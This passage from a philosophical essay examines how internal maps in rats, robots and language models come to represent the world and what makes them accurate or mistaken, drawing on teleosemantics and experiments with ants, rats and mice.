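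It is uncertain how far this describes real rats. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity*, points out that a set of place cells is not yet a structural representation, and Shea has conceded to her that showing the cells amount to a map would take more detail. Artiga (2026) argues more generally that, on any interpretation, it is unclear whether structural representation can play the role that recent theories give it. In Shea's own example, correspondence only partly fixes what the cells represent, since correlation ties them to places and the standard of success comes from a third source.

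### Functions

Correlation has trouble explaining error without a standard of success. If correlation alone determined what a brain area represents, the area that responds to both faces and electrical outlets would represent "face or outlet" and would never be wrong. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem.

Teleosemantic theories answer Fodor by appealing to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating faces even when an electrical outlet triggers it. The state's content depends on its function, which is determined by its history.

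The main theories disagree about which part of the history matters. Ruth Millikan asks what had to be true of the world for the mechanisms that use a state to have succeeded in the past. Fred Dretske stressed learning. If learning gives an animal's internal state control over a movement because the state indicates some condition, the state acquires the function of indicating that condition. Karen Neander asked what a sensory system was selected to respond to. When a frog snaps at prey, Millikan's theory implies that the state triggering the snap represents food, because only food helped the frog's ancestors. On Neander's theory, the state represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds to those features. If the frog snaps at a passing inedible pellet, it has therefore made a mistake on Millikan's theory but has seen correctly on Neander's.

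Shea's version relies on what he calls task functions. To be a task function of a system, an outcome must be one the system produces robustly, meaning from varied starting points and despite disturbances. The outcome must also have helped establish or preserve the system's tendency to produce it, through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by keeping the system going. Deliberate design can replace this history, but the content then depends on the designer's mind, so designed cases can't explain where content comes from in the first place.

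He illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line and stops at a charging point. An internal register tracks its position, and the machine drives its wheels according to the difference between the register and a stored value. Reaching the charger is the machine's task function because doing so has kept it running. If noise disturbs the register and the machine stops somewhere else, it fails because the register misrepresented its position.

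Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to represent, because at some step the explanation relies on concepts that apply only to systems already organised to represent. The machine also helps with this objection. Its battery runs down unless it reaches the charger, and that doesn't seem to depend on the machine already being organised to represent. Wu could reply that the machine lacks the richer sort of representation he has in mind, which supports inference and combining concepts.

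### A robot in a building

Suppose a robot learns by trial and error to reach the chargers in an office building, receiving a reward each time it arrives. After training, certain states of its network occur at certain corridor junctions, and the robot chooses its route by following links between these states. When engineers delete a link, the robot stops choosing the matching corridor.

This robot satisfies Shea's account in much the same way as the rat. Its processing follows the links in its map, corridors matter to reaching a charger, and the match between links and corridors explains why the robot gets there. Rewards for reaching a charger have shaped its behaviour, so reaching one is its task function. Its sensors tie each state to a junction. If builders brick up a corridor overnight, the robot's map is wrong until the robot learns that the corridor is closed.

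It is less clear what the map is about if the engineers trained the robot in a simulator. Arrivals in a simulated building would then have shaped its network, so a strictly historical theory seems to imply that its map is about simulated corridors. The engineers intended the map for the real building, but content that comes from their intentions is borrowed. On Shea's account, the robot could soon acquire content of its own, because a few real trips to the charger would start to explain why it is still running.

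If the robot is moved to a second building with a different layout, its model's content and target are no longer the same. The robot's history still ties the model's links to the corridors where it learned, but the robot is now using them to get around the new building, like the visitor who brought the map of the wrong town.

### The text-boundedness challenge

A language model that has only read about the building has never entered a corridor or run low on power. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this situation in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Its messages about coconuts may be convincing, but it has never encountered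 a coconut and has no way to connect the word with one.

Structural correspondence seems to explain how the octopus could represent things it has never encountered, because one pattern can match another without any contact between them. In 2021, for example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that in several text-trained models, words for similar colours produce similar activity, in a pattern that modestly resembles human colour perception. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding that the models represent colours. The match might be a coincidence. Or the models might be exploiting a match with the way people use colour words. Because that usage mirrors the colours, the models' activity would then match the colours too, but only as a side effect.

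He therefore asks two questions about any such correspondence. The first is whether the model's processing responds to the internal relation. He finds some evidence that it does in a 2024 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who asked language models for the capitals of countries. At certain layers, the models turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to their internal state. The researchers could push a model towards "Beijing" by adding the same numbers while it was processing "China". This had no effect in 37% of cases, so the added numbers explain only part of how the models find capitals.

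The other question is whether the model succeeds because its internal relations match the world. That depends on what counts as success for a language model. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but the news hardly spreads, so most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. The answer "Warsaw" is then a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write.

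Iwan Williams holds that a model's training determines which part of the world it is about. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model according to how well it predicted the token that came next. A false continuation that people often write does just as well as a true one, so the task of a model with only this training is to produce probable text. Developers often fine-tune a model further using human judgments of its answers. If raters mark answers down for being false, then truth has helped shape the model's behaviour, and giving true answers can be one of its tasks.

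This doesn't settle what a pre-trained model represents on the way to its predictions. To continue a passage in the voice of someone who is bad at geography, a model might first work out the true capital and then depart from it, or it might use only the statistics linking the names of countries and cities. Iwan Williams proposes to separate these possibilities with cases such as Australia, whose capital is Canberra but whose most frequently mentioned city may be Sydney. An experimenter could adjust the model's internal geometry to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the word statistics instead, and see which change improves performance more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a pre-trained model and truer answers for a fine-tuned one. Williams knows of no experiment that has made the full comparison. He therefore answers the challenge by saying that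 a text-only model could represent the world, but that the evidence doesn't yet show whether any does.

### What training selects for

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a more negative conclusion. It argues from teleosemantics that the internal states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in raters' judgments, but not towards the world itself. The paper adds that a model may not need to represent the world to understand things about it.

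The argument about pre-training relies on a quick inference from what training rewards to what the trained model represents. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn that a model trained to predict tokens may do more than predict them. A rat is rewarded for finding food as it learns, yet on Shea's account its place cells represent places, because representing places helps it find food. Similarly, representing countries and capitals might help a model predict text. Iwan Williams's experiment would test whether it does.

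Millière and Buckner report a rival argument about fine-tuning from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière. Fine-tuning a model on people's ratings of factual accuracy selects internal states because they help the model get facts right, and this can give those states the function of representing the world. On this argument, a body and sensors are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world.

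The two positions disagree about a case where Poland moves its capital to Kraków. Raters who haven't heard the news will still reward "Warsaw", which suggests that training selects for what raters believe. But the immediate cause of a reward can't always fix content. If it did, a rat's map would represent only the location of sweet tastes, since saccharin rewards a rat without feeding it. Raters usually believe that Warsaw is the capital because it is, just as sweet things have usually been nourishing. Anyone who accepts that the rat represents the location of food therefore needs a further reason to say that a language model represents only raters' beliefs. There may be such a reason where raters share a misconception, because training will then favour the misconception over the truth. That reason is weaker where a computer checks the model's work, for instance by running a program the model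 has written, because the reward then doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the most favourable view of language models. They draw five conditions from different theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. Internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They acknowledge that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, but think that a model can come to do so because it helps predict text.

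One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose internal activity reveals the position of the pieces. It is good evidence that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of what generates them. It doesn't help much with the Warsaw example, though, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas text about Poland doesn't determine where the capital is and may still name Warsaw after the capital has moved. The main dispute is over whether training selects for representing the world, which the 2026 conference paper can deny while accepting that training is a kind of selection.

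### A network assembled by chance

Theories that rely on history have a strange consequence, which Donald Davidson made famous in 1987. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical duplicate of a man. The duplicate would walk and talk like the man but have no evolutionary or personal past, so according to these theories, nothing in its head would be about anything.

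Neural networks allow a cleaner version of the case. Suppose a faulty program fills a network with random numbers that happen to match exactly those of the robot trained in the office building. With a million connections stored at 16 bits each, the odds are one in 2 to the power of 16 million. Training played no part in producing this network's numbers, whereas an ordinary copy of the trained network has its numbers as a result of the training, much as an animal inherits traits that selection shaped in its ancestors. Yet if the chance network were installed in an identical robot, the robot would drive to the charger at the first attempt, and deleting a link would change its route in the same way. This gives some reason to think that if the trained network represents the corridors, the chance network does too.

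Shea accepts that the chance network represents nothing at first. The match between its links and the corridors explains how it reaches the charger, but nothing yet makes reaching the charger a success. Suppose a random fault makes each robot reliably stop one metre short. The trained robot is failing, because its past rewards made reaching the charger its goal. For the newly assembled robot, stopping short could just as well be a new goal that it achieves perfectly. If whatever a system reliably does counted as success, no system could reliably go wrong. Shea gives an example of one that does, a guided missile that misjudges its position and always lands a kilometre north of its target.

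On his account, the chance network would soon represent something. After it had recharged a few times, reaching the charger would help explain why it was still running, and stopping short would be a failure. This is easier to accept than a theory that ties content to evolutionary history alone, on which the network would never represent anything, however long it ran. An engineer could also supply a standard of success by using the robot to deliver parcels, but success would then be relative to her purposes.

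We can predict the two robots' movements without knowing their histories, because their networks are identical and will do the same things. But at least on the first day, we need those histories to say that one of them is mistaken. The same is true of a language model and its chance duplicate. An investigator could measure how each one's answers change when she alters its internal geometry, but she couldn't tell whether to score those answers for truth or for probability without knowing how the model was made or what people use it for.

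## What it means for an internal map to be accurate or wrong

Once something has determined which town an agent's map is about, an investigator can compare the map with that town. The agent's map of the six-junction town shows six real streets and one that doesn't exist, between B and E. The sentence "a street joins B to E" is simply false, but describing the map only as false would ignore the six streets it gets right.

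### True sentences and accurate maps

Some philosophers have nevertheless given maps truth conditions. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, describes two proposals from the 1990s. Pratt counts a symbol on a map as true if the thing it stands for is at the matching place, and the whole map as true if every symbol is true and the map leaves out nothing of the kinds it marks. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi start from coloured areas. If blue stands for water, the blue on a map is true when water covers all the matching places and no others. Camp thinks both proposals get the truth conditions largely right for the simple maps they cover, although she denies that maps have the structure of sentences.

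On either proposal, one false street makes the agent's map false. A map that joined every junction to every other would also be false, but with nine false streets it would be much worse. Accuracy can distinguish the two maps because it comes in degrees. Camp contrasts it with truth, which is all or nothing, and adds that accuracy is always accuracy in some respect. She doesn't think this contrast neatly separates maps from sentences, since people sometimes call a map true and often call a long book inaccurate.

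In *More about Error*, the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguishes truth, which relates a representation to the facts, from accuracy, which relates it to its target. If a train leaves at 9:00, "it leaves at 9:05" and "it leaves at noon" are both false, but the first is closer to the target.

Maps also differ from sentences because, as Camp points out, a marker on a map always means that a certain thing is at a certain place. A sentence can report that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without saying where, but showing this on a map requires putting the person somewhere.

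In *Mapping content*, Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue that mammals' cognitive maps also differ in structure from beliefs and desires, and are therefore probably non-conceptual. If they are right, a rat can have an inaccurate map without having a false belief, so a theory of false belief won't explain what is wrong with the map.

Some inaccuracies come from the map's format. Suppose the agent can record a street only as a plain line between two junctions, and the street from A to B is one-way. If the agent draws the line, the map wrongly predicts that it can go from B to A, and if it doesn't, the map wrongly predicts that it can't go from A to B. Cummins calls this a forced error, because the agent has no correct way to represent the street. The false street from B to E is an unforced error, because the agent could have represented that part of the town correctly by leaving the line out.

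Grading a map also requires choosing what to measure. Davis's 1988 paper on mobile robots, *Error correction in large-scale cognitive maps*, lists several tests for whether a simplified outline is close enough to a real shape. One is whether every point on the drawn boundary lies near the real boundary. Another is whether every point on the real boundary lies near the drawn one. A third is whether the two shapes differ little in area.

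Suppose a robot's map shows a lake as an oval but leaves out a long, narrow inlet. The oval passes the first and third tests but fails the second, because the far end of the inlet is far from anything on the map. The robot could use the oval to estimate how much water the lake holds, but not to plan a drive along the shore.

### Omission and error

It is hard to decide whether the missing inlet is a mistake or only an omission. Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022) reports an example from the philosopher Ben Bronner that shows why. A map marks mountains north of a river and none to the south, but there are mountains on both sides. People tend to call the map inaccurate, although the sentence "there are mountains north of the river" would be true. Yet if a map shows only some of the world's capitals, we call it incomplete and don't conclude that the others don't exist.

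Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, uses the term Absence Intuition for the idea that if a marker for some property appears on a map, its absence elsewhere on the map means that the property is absent there. Rescorla takes this as evidence that maps don't work by applying predicates to places, because calling one thing tall doesn't imply that everything else is short.

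Camp finds the intuition strong for published maps meant for general navigation but much weaker for informal ones. If she sketches the way from a hotel to a party and marks a petrol station just before a crucial turn, nobody infers that there are no others along the route. Pratt treats the inference from absence as ordinary default reasoning, in which we assume that someone who mentions the exceptions has mentioned them all. His explanation allows for the difference between published and informal maps, because how far we assume this depends on what the map is for and how much its maker knew.

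The way an agent uses its internal map can settle what a gap in the map means, even though the map has no maker whose intentions we could consult. Suppose the map shows five of a town's six streets correctly but has no line from C to F. If the agent's planner treats a missing line as a missing street, it will send the agent from C to F by way of B, A, D and E, a walk of five streets instead of one. The gap then works as a false prediction that no street joins C and F. If the planner instead treats the gap as unexplored, it may send the agent to look, and the map is merely incomplete. Davis recommends that robot designers decide such matters explicitly, because otherwise two parts of a robot's software may interpret the same map in conflicting ways.

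An accurate map can still lead to a bad choice because of what it omits. A cyclist whose map leaves out hills may choose the steepest route in town, although everything on the map is correct. Kukla (2024), in *Maps and the Epistemic Risks of Visual Representation*, argues that a map can be accurate by its own conventions and still mislead people or hide important patterns.

### Four faults

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, built his account of error on the difference between a representation's content and its target. His main example is a chess program that needs to represent the board as it would be after a move it is considering. It mistakenly represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the move. The representation depicts the stalemate correctly, and the error lies in using it for the position that would follow the move.

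According to Cummins, error is possible because what the program needs to represent at that point depends on the job it is doing, not on which representation it produces. This also means that error isn't the same as falsehood. He imagines an exam that asks for the best description of an effect in letter recognition. A student answers that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, but people also recognise them more easily in pronounceable non-words. The student's answer is true, but it is still an error because its target was the whole effect and it describes only part of it.

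The same distinction helps to separate four faults that can leave an agent lost.

The first is a wrong map, like the one with the false street. The agent uses it in the right town, but what it shows doesn't match the town.

An agent may also have an accurate map but be wrong about where it is on it. Suppose its map of the streets is perfect, but its state encoding places it at A when it is at D. To reach C, it plans to go east twice, which takes it from D to E and then F. Both moves seem to go as planned, and the agent stops one street short of C as if it had arrived. The error is in its state encoding, whose target is the agent's present location, and not in its transition model.

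An agent may also consult the wrong map, like a visitor who brought a map of the next town. Redrawing that map would only make things worse. Davis includes a similar mistake among the ways errors enter a robot's map. The robot takes its location for a similar place it has visited before.

Finally, a map may go out of date. If the council closes the street from A to D overnight, the agent's map no longer fits the town, although nothing on the map has changed. The map is supposed to represent the town as it is now, so its target has changed. A historian could still use the same map correctly to represent the town as it was last week. An outdated map fails to fit its target, like any other wrong map. But knowing that it used to be accurate helps in correcting it, because the agent's method of learning may be sound and only need repeating.

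Facchin's point that a failed action doesn't show what went wrong applies to all four faults. Suppose the agent has the perfect map, locates itself at A, and finds no street leading south to D. The council may have closed the street, or the agent may be at B, where no street has ever led south, or in another town. If it is at B and responds by deleting A–D, it will introduce an error into a correct map. Davis counts mistaken corrections among the sources of error, and argues that general methods for weighing evidence aren't enough to prevent them and that a robot needs techniques designed for maps.

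### The cost of one false street

Despite the false street from B to E, the agent's map gives the right shortest distance, counted in streets, for 14 of the 15 pairs formed by the six junctions. The exception is B and E, which are one street apart on the map and three apart in the town. For every other pair, the shortest route using the false street is no shorter than the shortest real route.

Now suppose the council closes the street from A to D and tells the agent, which deletes it from the map.

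```
Town                    Map
A --- B --- C           A --- B --- C
            |                 |     |
D --- E --- F           D --- E --- F
```

The map still has one false street and no other mistake about which junctions are joined. But four of the 15 distances are now wrong, each two streets too short.

| Pair | Distance on the map | Distance in the town |
|---|---|---|
| A–D | 3 | 5 |
| A–E | 2 | 4 |
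| B–D | 2 | 4 |
| B–E | 1 | 3 |

The street from A to D had kept the other three distances right by providing real routes as short as those using the false street. Without it, the false street makes all four distances on the map too short. The map is as accurate as before by one measure but considerably less accurate by the other, even though the agent updated it correctly.

The agent still gets from A to C. The shortest route is A–B–C both on the map and in the town, so the agent relies on only two lines of the map, both correct, and never tries the false street. Its arrival therefore gives no evidence about the rest of the map.

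A correct distance doesn't guarantee a good route, either. Before the closure, the map correctly puts A two streets from E, but it shows two routes of that length, A–D–E and A–B–E. If the agent chooses the second, it gets to B, finds no street to E, and has to walk three more streets, for a total of four instead of two. The same risk affects six of the 14 correct distances. If we scored the map by whether all its shortest routes exist, it would get only eight of the 15 pairs right.

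After the closure, a trip from A to D shows the reverse. The map puts D three streets away, but it is five. The agent sets off for B, finds no street from there to E, and goes on through C, F and E. B is on the only real route, so the agent walks five streets, the fewest possible. Cummins distinguishes the size of an error from its seriousness. His example of a small error with serious results is mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one.

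### Predictions with probabilities

A map is either right or wrong about whether a street exists, but many models assign probabilities. Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* describes how cognitive scientists have used such models to explain perception, motor control and navigation. To judge their accuracy, we need to compare the probabilities they assign with what happens.

Suppose a ferry from F to an island runs on 90% of days, and the agent's model gives it a 70% chance each day. The simplest measure of the error is the difference, 0.2. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts, on average, than one with the right figure would. Each day, we take the probability the model gave to what actually happened and score it by the negative of its natural logarithm, so a lower score is better. If p is the true chance that the ferry runs and q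 is the model's figure, the average difference in score is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, this is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.116 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

The two measures can disagree about which model is better. A model that was certain the ferry would run would be off by only 0.1, half the error of the 70% model. But its divergence would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a cancellation, which happens one day in ten. The first measure is adequate if we only need the probability to be close, but the second is better at detecting a model that would leave the agent with no plan for a cancellation.

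One cancelled ferry doesn't show whether the ferry's true chance of running is 90% or 70%. A cancellation has a 10% chance if the true figure is 90% and a 30% chance if it is 70%, so even when 90% is right, one cancellation favours 70% by three to one. If the ferry runs on the other nine days out of ten, the ten days together favour 90% by about 3.2 to one. Over 100 days with the same proportion of cancellations, the evidence favours 90% by more than 100,000 to one, provided that the days are independent and the ferry's reliability hasn't changed. An agent whose model gives exactly the right probability can still go to the dock on a day when the ferry is cancelled.

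A figure of 90% may also omit what an agent most needs to know on a given morning. If the ferry stays in port exactly when the wind is strong, an agent that checks the wind could predict every crossing. The 90% model is completely accurate about how often the ferry runs, but a model that includes the wind will better predict whether it runs on any given day.

### A doubled map and a doubled odometer

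To use any of these measures, we must know how to read the model's figures. *Maps, narratives, and abstraction* (2008) observes that we must apply a map's conventions to learn what it means, and so to judge its accuracy. Nguyen and Frigg (2021), in *Maps, Models, and Representation*, argue that maps and scientific models represent in the same way, through a key that connects their features with properties of the target. The Mercator map of the world, for example, greatly enlarges regions near the poles, so a reader who compares areas by eye without allowing for this will think Greenland is about as big as Africa.

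An internal map has no printed key giving its scale, so it can be hard to say whether its distances are wrong. Suppose a robot's map of a town lists every street at twice its length in metres, so a 100-metre street is listed as 200. The robot's odometer also counts two units for every metre. To drive the length of that street, the robot goes until the odometer reads 200, and it stops in the right place. Its other trips work equally well.

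We could conclude that both parts are wrong and their errors cancel out. Or neither may be wrong, because 200 in this robot means what we call 100 metres, just as 212°F and 100°C are the same temperature. If only the odometer uses the map, nothing inside the robot favours the first answer. An engineer who meant the numbers to be metres could call both parts faulty, but she would be applying her own convention.

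One of Camp's examples supports the second answer. She imagines drawing a plan of the estate she will build if she wins the lottery, without deciding on its scale or location. The plan still rules out many arrangements, such as one with the pond on the wrong side of the house. A map without a scale represents only proportions, which stay the same if every distance is doubled.

The answer changes if the robot gets a battery gauge that gives its remaining range in metres, which the planner compares with distances on the map. For a trip of 600 metres, the map gives 1,200. If the gauge reads 1,000, the planner rejects a trip the robot could easily make. The map was accurate before the gauge was added, and its numbers haven't changed. But the planner now treats those numbers as metres, which makes them wrong by a factor of two.

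A map's accuracy can depend on other components in the system. Cummins rejects all theories on which use determines content, because he thinks they leave too little room for error. The robot example partly answers this objection. If only one component uses the map, and does so in a way that always works, the map cannot be wrong about scale. But when several components share a scale, their combined use can determine what the numbers mean, so one component can be wrong by the standard the others set.

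### Errors the agent can detect

Suppose the robot also has a laser rangefinder that measures distances in metres. It reads 100 for a street that the map gives as 200, so the robot could detect the conflict without an engineer. Bielecka (2025) holds in *What is Misrepresentation?* that misrepresentation matters when the system itself can detect it. Her account of error relies on coherence. Like Gładziejewski's condition of error detection, it requires the system only to discover that two of its representations disagree, not to compare them with the world directly.

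An error can explain why an agent stops, looks around or deletes a street from its map only if the agent itself detects the error, not if only an observer can see it. Tying misrepresentation to detection by the agent also answers the suspicion that scientists merely project their own standards of accuracy onto brains and machines, because the standard would then belong to the system.

But undetected errors explain behaviour too. The agent that mistook D for A went east twice and stopped at F. None of its representations conflicted on the way, but its mistake about where it started still explains where it ended up. Someone who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one may eat it and die without learning of the mistake. Cummins's chess program also rejects its move without detecting that it had represented the wrong position. On his account, error requires only a mismatch between content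 and target, whether or not the system can compare them.

Bielecka could reply that the error only has to be detectable. The person who ate the mushroom could have looked more closely, and the agent could have checked whether F looked like C. But it is hard to decide how much help to allow. With enough extra sensors, any agent could detect any error, so the requirement would exclude nothing. If we allow only the checks the agent can actually make, then a simple robot that can't recognise junctions isn't misrepresenting anything when it mistakes D for A. Yet it would stop at F for the same reason as the more capable agent. The ability to detect errors therefore seems to explain how an agent corrects its map better than it explains what makes the map wrong.

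## Evidence from ants, rats and people

A desert ant can misjudge the distance to its nest and not detect the mistake until it arrives where the nest should be. Experimenters use mistakes like this to find out what an animal's internal state represents. An animal that reaches its goal might have used a map, a smell or a familiar view. If an experimenter changes one thing and the animal then misses its goal by an amount that only one of these explanations predicts, that explanation becomes much more likely.

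### Ants on stilts

*Cataglyphis* ants wander over the salt pans of North Africa looking for food, then run straight back to the nest. They find the way by path integration, taking their direction from the sky. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether the ants measure distance by their strides. They trained ants to walk along a straight channel to a feeder 10 metres from the nest. They then caught ants at the feeder, lengthened the legs of some with pig bristles and cut the legs of others short. Each ant set off for home in a parallel test channel, and the experimenters recorded where it stopped running steadily and began to search for the nest. They retested the altered ants some days later, after the ants had walked from the nest to the feeder on their lengthened or shortened legs.

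| Legs | Median distance run, legs altered at the feeder | Median distance run, same altered legs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (unaltered) | 10.20 m | – |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Each group had 25 ants. The results suggest that an ant takes about as many strides on the way home as it took on the way out. If its strides have become longer in the meantime, it goes too far.

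Ants on stilts walked slightly more slowly than normal ants, at 0.29 metres per second instead of 0.31, so if they had judged distance by time, they would have covered only about 9.5 metres. Ants don't seem to measure distance by effort either, because carrying a load doesn't affect their estimates. They do make some use of the ground moving past their eyes, and *Two distance memories in desert ants* treats this as a second odometer, separate from the one based on strides. But the sand in the channels was too fine for the ants to see its grains.

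Counting strides explains the direction of the errors better than their size. The stilts lengthened the ants' strides by only about 14%, which predicts a run of 11.6 metres, well short of the observed 15.3. The experimenters predicted 14.25 metres by assuming that the ants ran at 0.48 metres per second, a speed that would have lengthened their strides further, but the ants on stilts ran more slowly than that.

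Whether the ants on stilts were wrong also depends on what an ant's running total represents. If it represents a number of strides, it was accurate, because the ants took roughly the right number. But *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that ants still judge the way home correctly after crossing a series of hills, where a simple count of strides would come out too high. *The desert ant odometer* (2007) likewise concludes that the mechanism takes account of stride length and walking speed. An ant gets home because its total matches distance over the ground, so on Shea's account the total represents that distance. On this account, the total was wrong when an ant on stilts ran past the point where the nest should have been, because it still put the nest several metres ahead. In the later test, the new legs had changed the scale of the outward and homeward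 journeys equally, and the error disappeared, as it did for the robot whose map and odometer both doubled every distance.

### Tolman's rats

An ant needs only a running total to do this. The idea that rats have something more, a cognitive map, comes from experiments in Edward Tolman's laboratory. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with many blind alleys. Some rats found food at the end every day. Others found none until the eleventh day, and until then they went into many more blind alleys than the fed rats. Once there was food, they quickly did as well. They seem to have learned the maze before they had a reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

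Even the unfed rats had improved a little before the eleventh day, so getting out of the maze may have been a small reward. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Latent learning also doesn't require a map of the maze's layout. A rat could have learned only that a left turn at one junction leads to the next junction and a right turn leads to a dead end. This is a transition model, which would stay the same if someone stretched or bent the corridors.

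Tolman and Honzik also built a maze with three routes to food, in which the two shorter routes shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, most rats that met the barrier on the shortest route went back and took the longest route without trying the middle one. This suggests that they knew where the routes joined, but again they didn't need to know distances or angles. Critics have also questioned the experiment's methods.

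Only Tolman's "sunburst" maze seemed to show that rats knew the direction of the food. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained 56 rats to follow a winding path from a round table to food. They then blocked the path and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table, one of which led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took that path, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

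The result has been very hard to repeat. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 13 studies containing 47 experiments, including the original. Animals or people preferred the shortcut at rates above chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no preference. Rats chose the neighbouring paths even in mazes where those paths led away from the food, perhaps because they were repeating the movement they had learned.

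Tolman's design also had several peculiarities. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, so a rat could have headed for the lamp. In later experiments, rats rarely did this, but people often did. The experimenters also didn't count choices of the six paths on one side, which led away from the food, and let any rat that chose one of them choose again. Duvelle and Grieves don't think these features explain the result, either individually or together.

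A rat that fails the test may still know where the food was. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* describes a virtual version of the maze in which the group that took the shortcut most often pointed to the goal no more accurately afterwards than the others. The sudden appearance of 18 paths may also have frightened the rats or prompted them to explore. Place cells can change where they fire when the shape of a place changes, so some rats may have been using a new map that didn't include the food. The sunburst maze is therefore weak evidence either way, and Bennett's complaint that nobody has ruled out simpler explanations of animals' shortcuts is still reasonable.

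### Sequences that run ahead of the rat

Researchers can also study a rat's map by recording from its brain, without waiting for the rat to take a shortcut. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded place cells in rats exploring an open arena two metres square, with 36 small wells in the floor. A rat had to find food in a randomly chosen well, then return to a "home" well that stayed the same for the session. While the rat paused before setting off for home, its place cells often fired in rapid sequences. Pfeiffer and Foster decoded these sequences as positions and found that they traced a path from the rat's location to the home well. This path tended to match the one the rat then took, even when it hadn't travelled to that well from that starting point before.

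*Is there a pilot in the brain?* uses the term replay for sequences that retrace earlier journeys. Replay takes only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and many believe it helps to store memories. The paper treats sequences that lead ahead of the animal as evidence of route planning. The brain wouldn't need a stored copy of every route to produce these sequences. The computational model in *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* generates them along new paths from a memory of the goal and the connections among place cells. Such a mechanism would use the links in the rat's map, much as Shea supposes.

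But the recordings are correlational. A rat might choose its route by some other means, and its place cells might then fire along that route without having helped to choose it. If place-cell sequences do plan the route, they may do so mainly before the animal sets off. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* reports that learning quickly brings the goal into the sequences that occur during ripples, which are short bursts of activity, typically during pauses. It did not find sequences directed at the goal during theta, the slower rhythm that accompanies movement.

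### Making a mouse act as if it were elsewhere

Researchers can test whether place cells influence behaviour by intervening on them. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in an unmarked reward zone near the far end, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. The trial failed if the mouse licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the end wall. The mice succeeded on about 61% of trials.

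The experimenters identified each mouse's place cells and where on the track they fired. They then used light to activate chosen cells for about a second whenever the mouse crossed the middle of the track. When they activated cells that normally fired in the reward zone, mice began licking in the middle of the track, although the screen still showed their actual location. On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded.

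Activating cells from the start of the track made the mice spend more time beyond the reward zone than before, as if they thought they had further to go, but didn't make them lick more in the middle. Activating a larger number of cells that weren't place cells did neither, so extra activity in the hippocampus alone doesn't explain the results.

It is less certain that the reward-zone cells represent a location. Mice also slow down, expect sugar and lick in the reward zone, so the cells could represent any of these things, or activating them could simply trigger a habit of licking. The overshooting is harder to explain this way, because the start of the track isn't associated with stopping late. But that result came from only seven mice, and Robinson and colleagues found that their technique probably activated some cells outside the area they were recording. The stimulation also changed the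 map. Many place cells, including some the experimenters hadn't targeted, fired in different places afterwards.

The experiment still provides the evidence needed for the use level, because it shows that place cells affect what a mouse does. The simplest explanation is that the rest of the brain uses their activity as a record of where the mouse is. On that explanation, the experimenters altered the mouse's state encoding. To show that a mouse chooses routes by following links between places, they would have had to alter one of those links, which they didn't do. Recordings like Pfeiffer and Foster's suggest that rats follow links, but they don't involve an intervention. The evidence that a brain uses its record of the present location is therefore still stronger than the evidence that it uses a map to plan.

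Navigation doesn't always need the hippocampus either, as the title of *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* indicates. Duvelle and Grieves describe a simplified sunburst maze in which rats with hippocampal damage inflicted after training took the shortcut as often as healthy rats, while those damaged before training took it less often. The hippocampus may help an animal learn about a place, which the animal can then cross with the help of other parts of the brain.

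### Space or predicted transitions

Even if place cells guide behaviour, they may not map space as such. In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed that the hippocampus contains a predictive map, in which a place is represented by where the animal is likely to go next. Their proposal uses a quantity called the successor representation:

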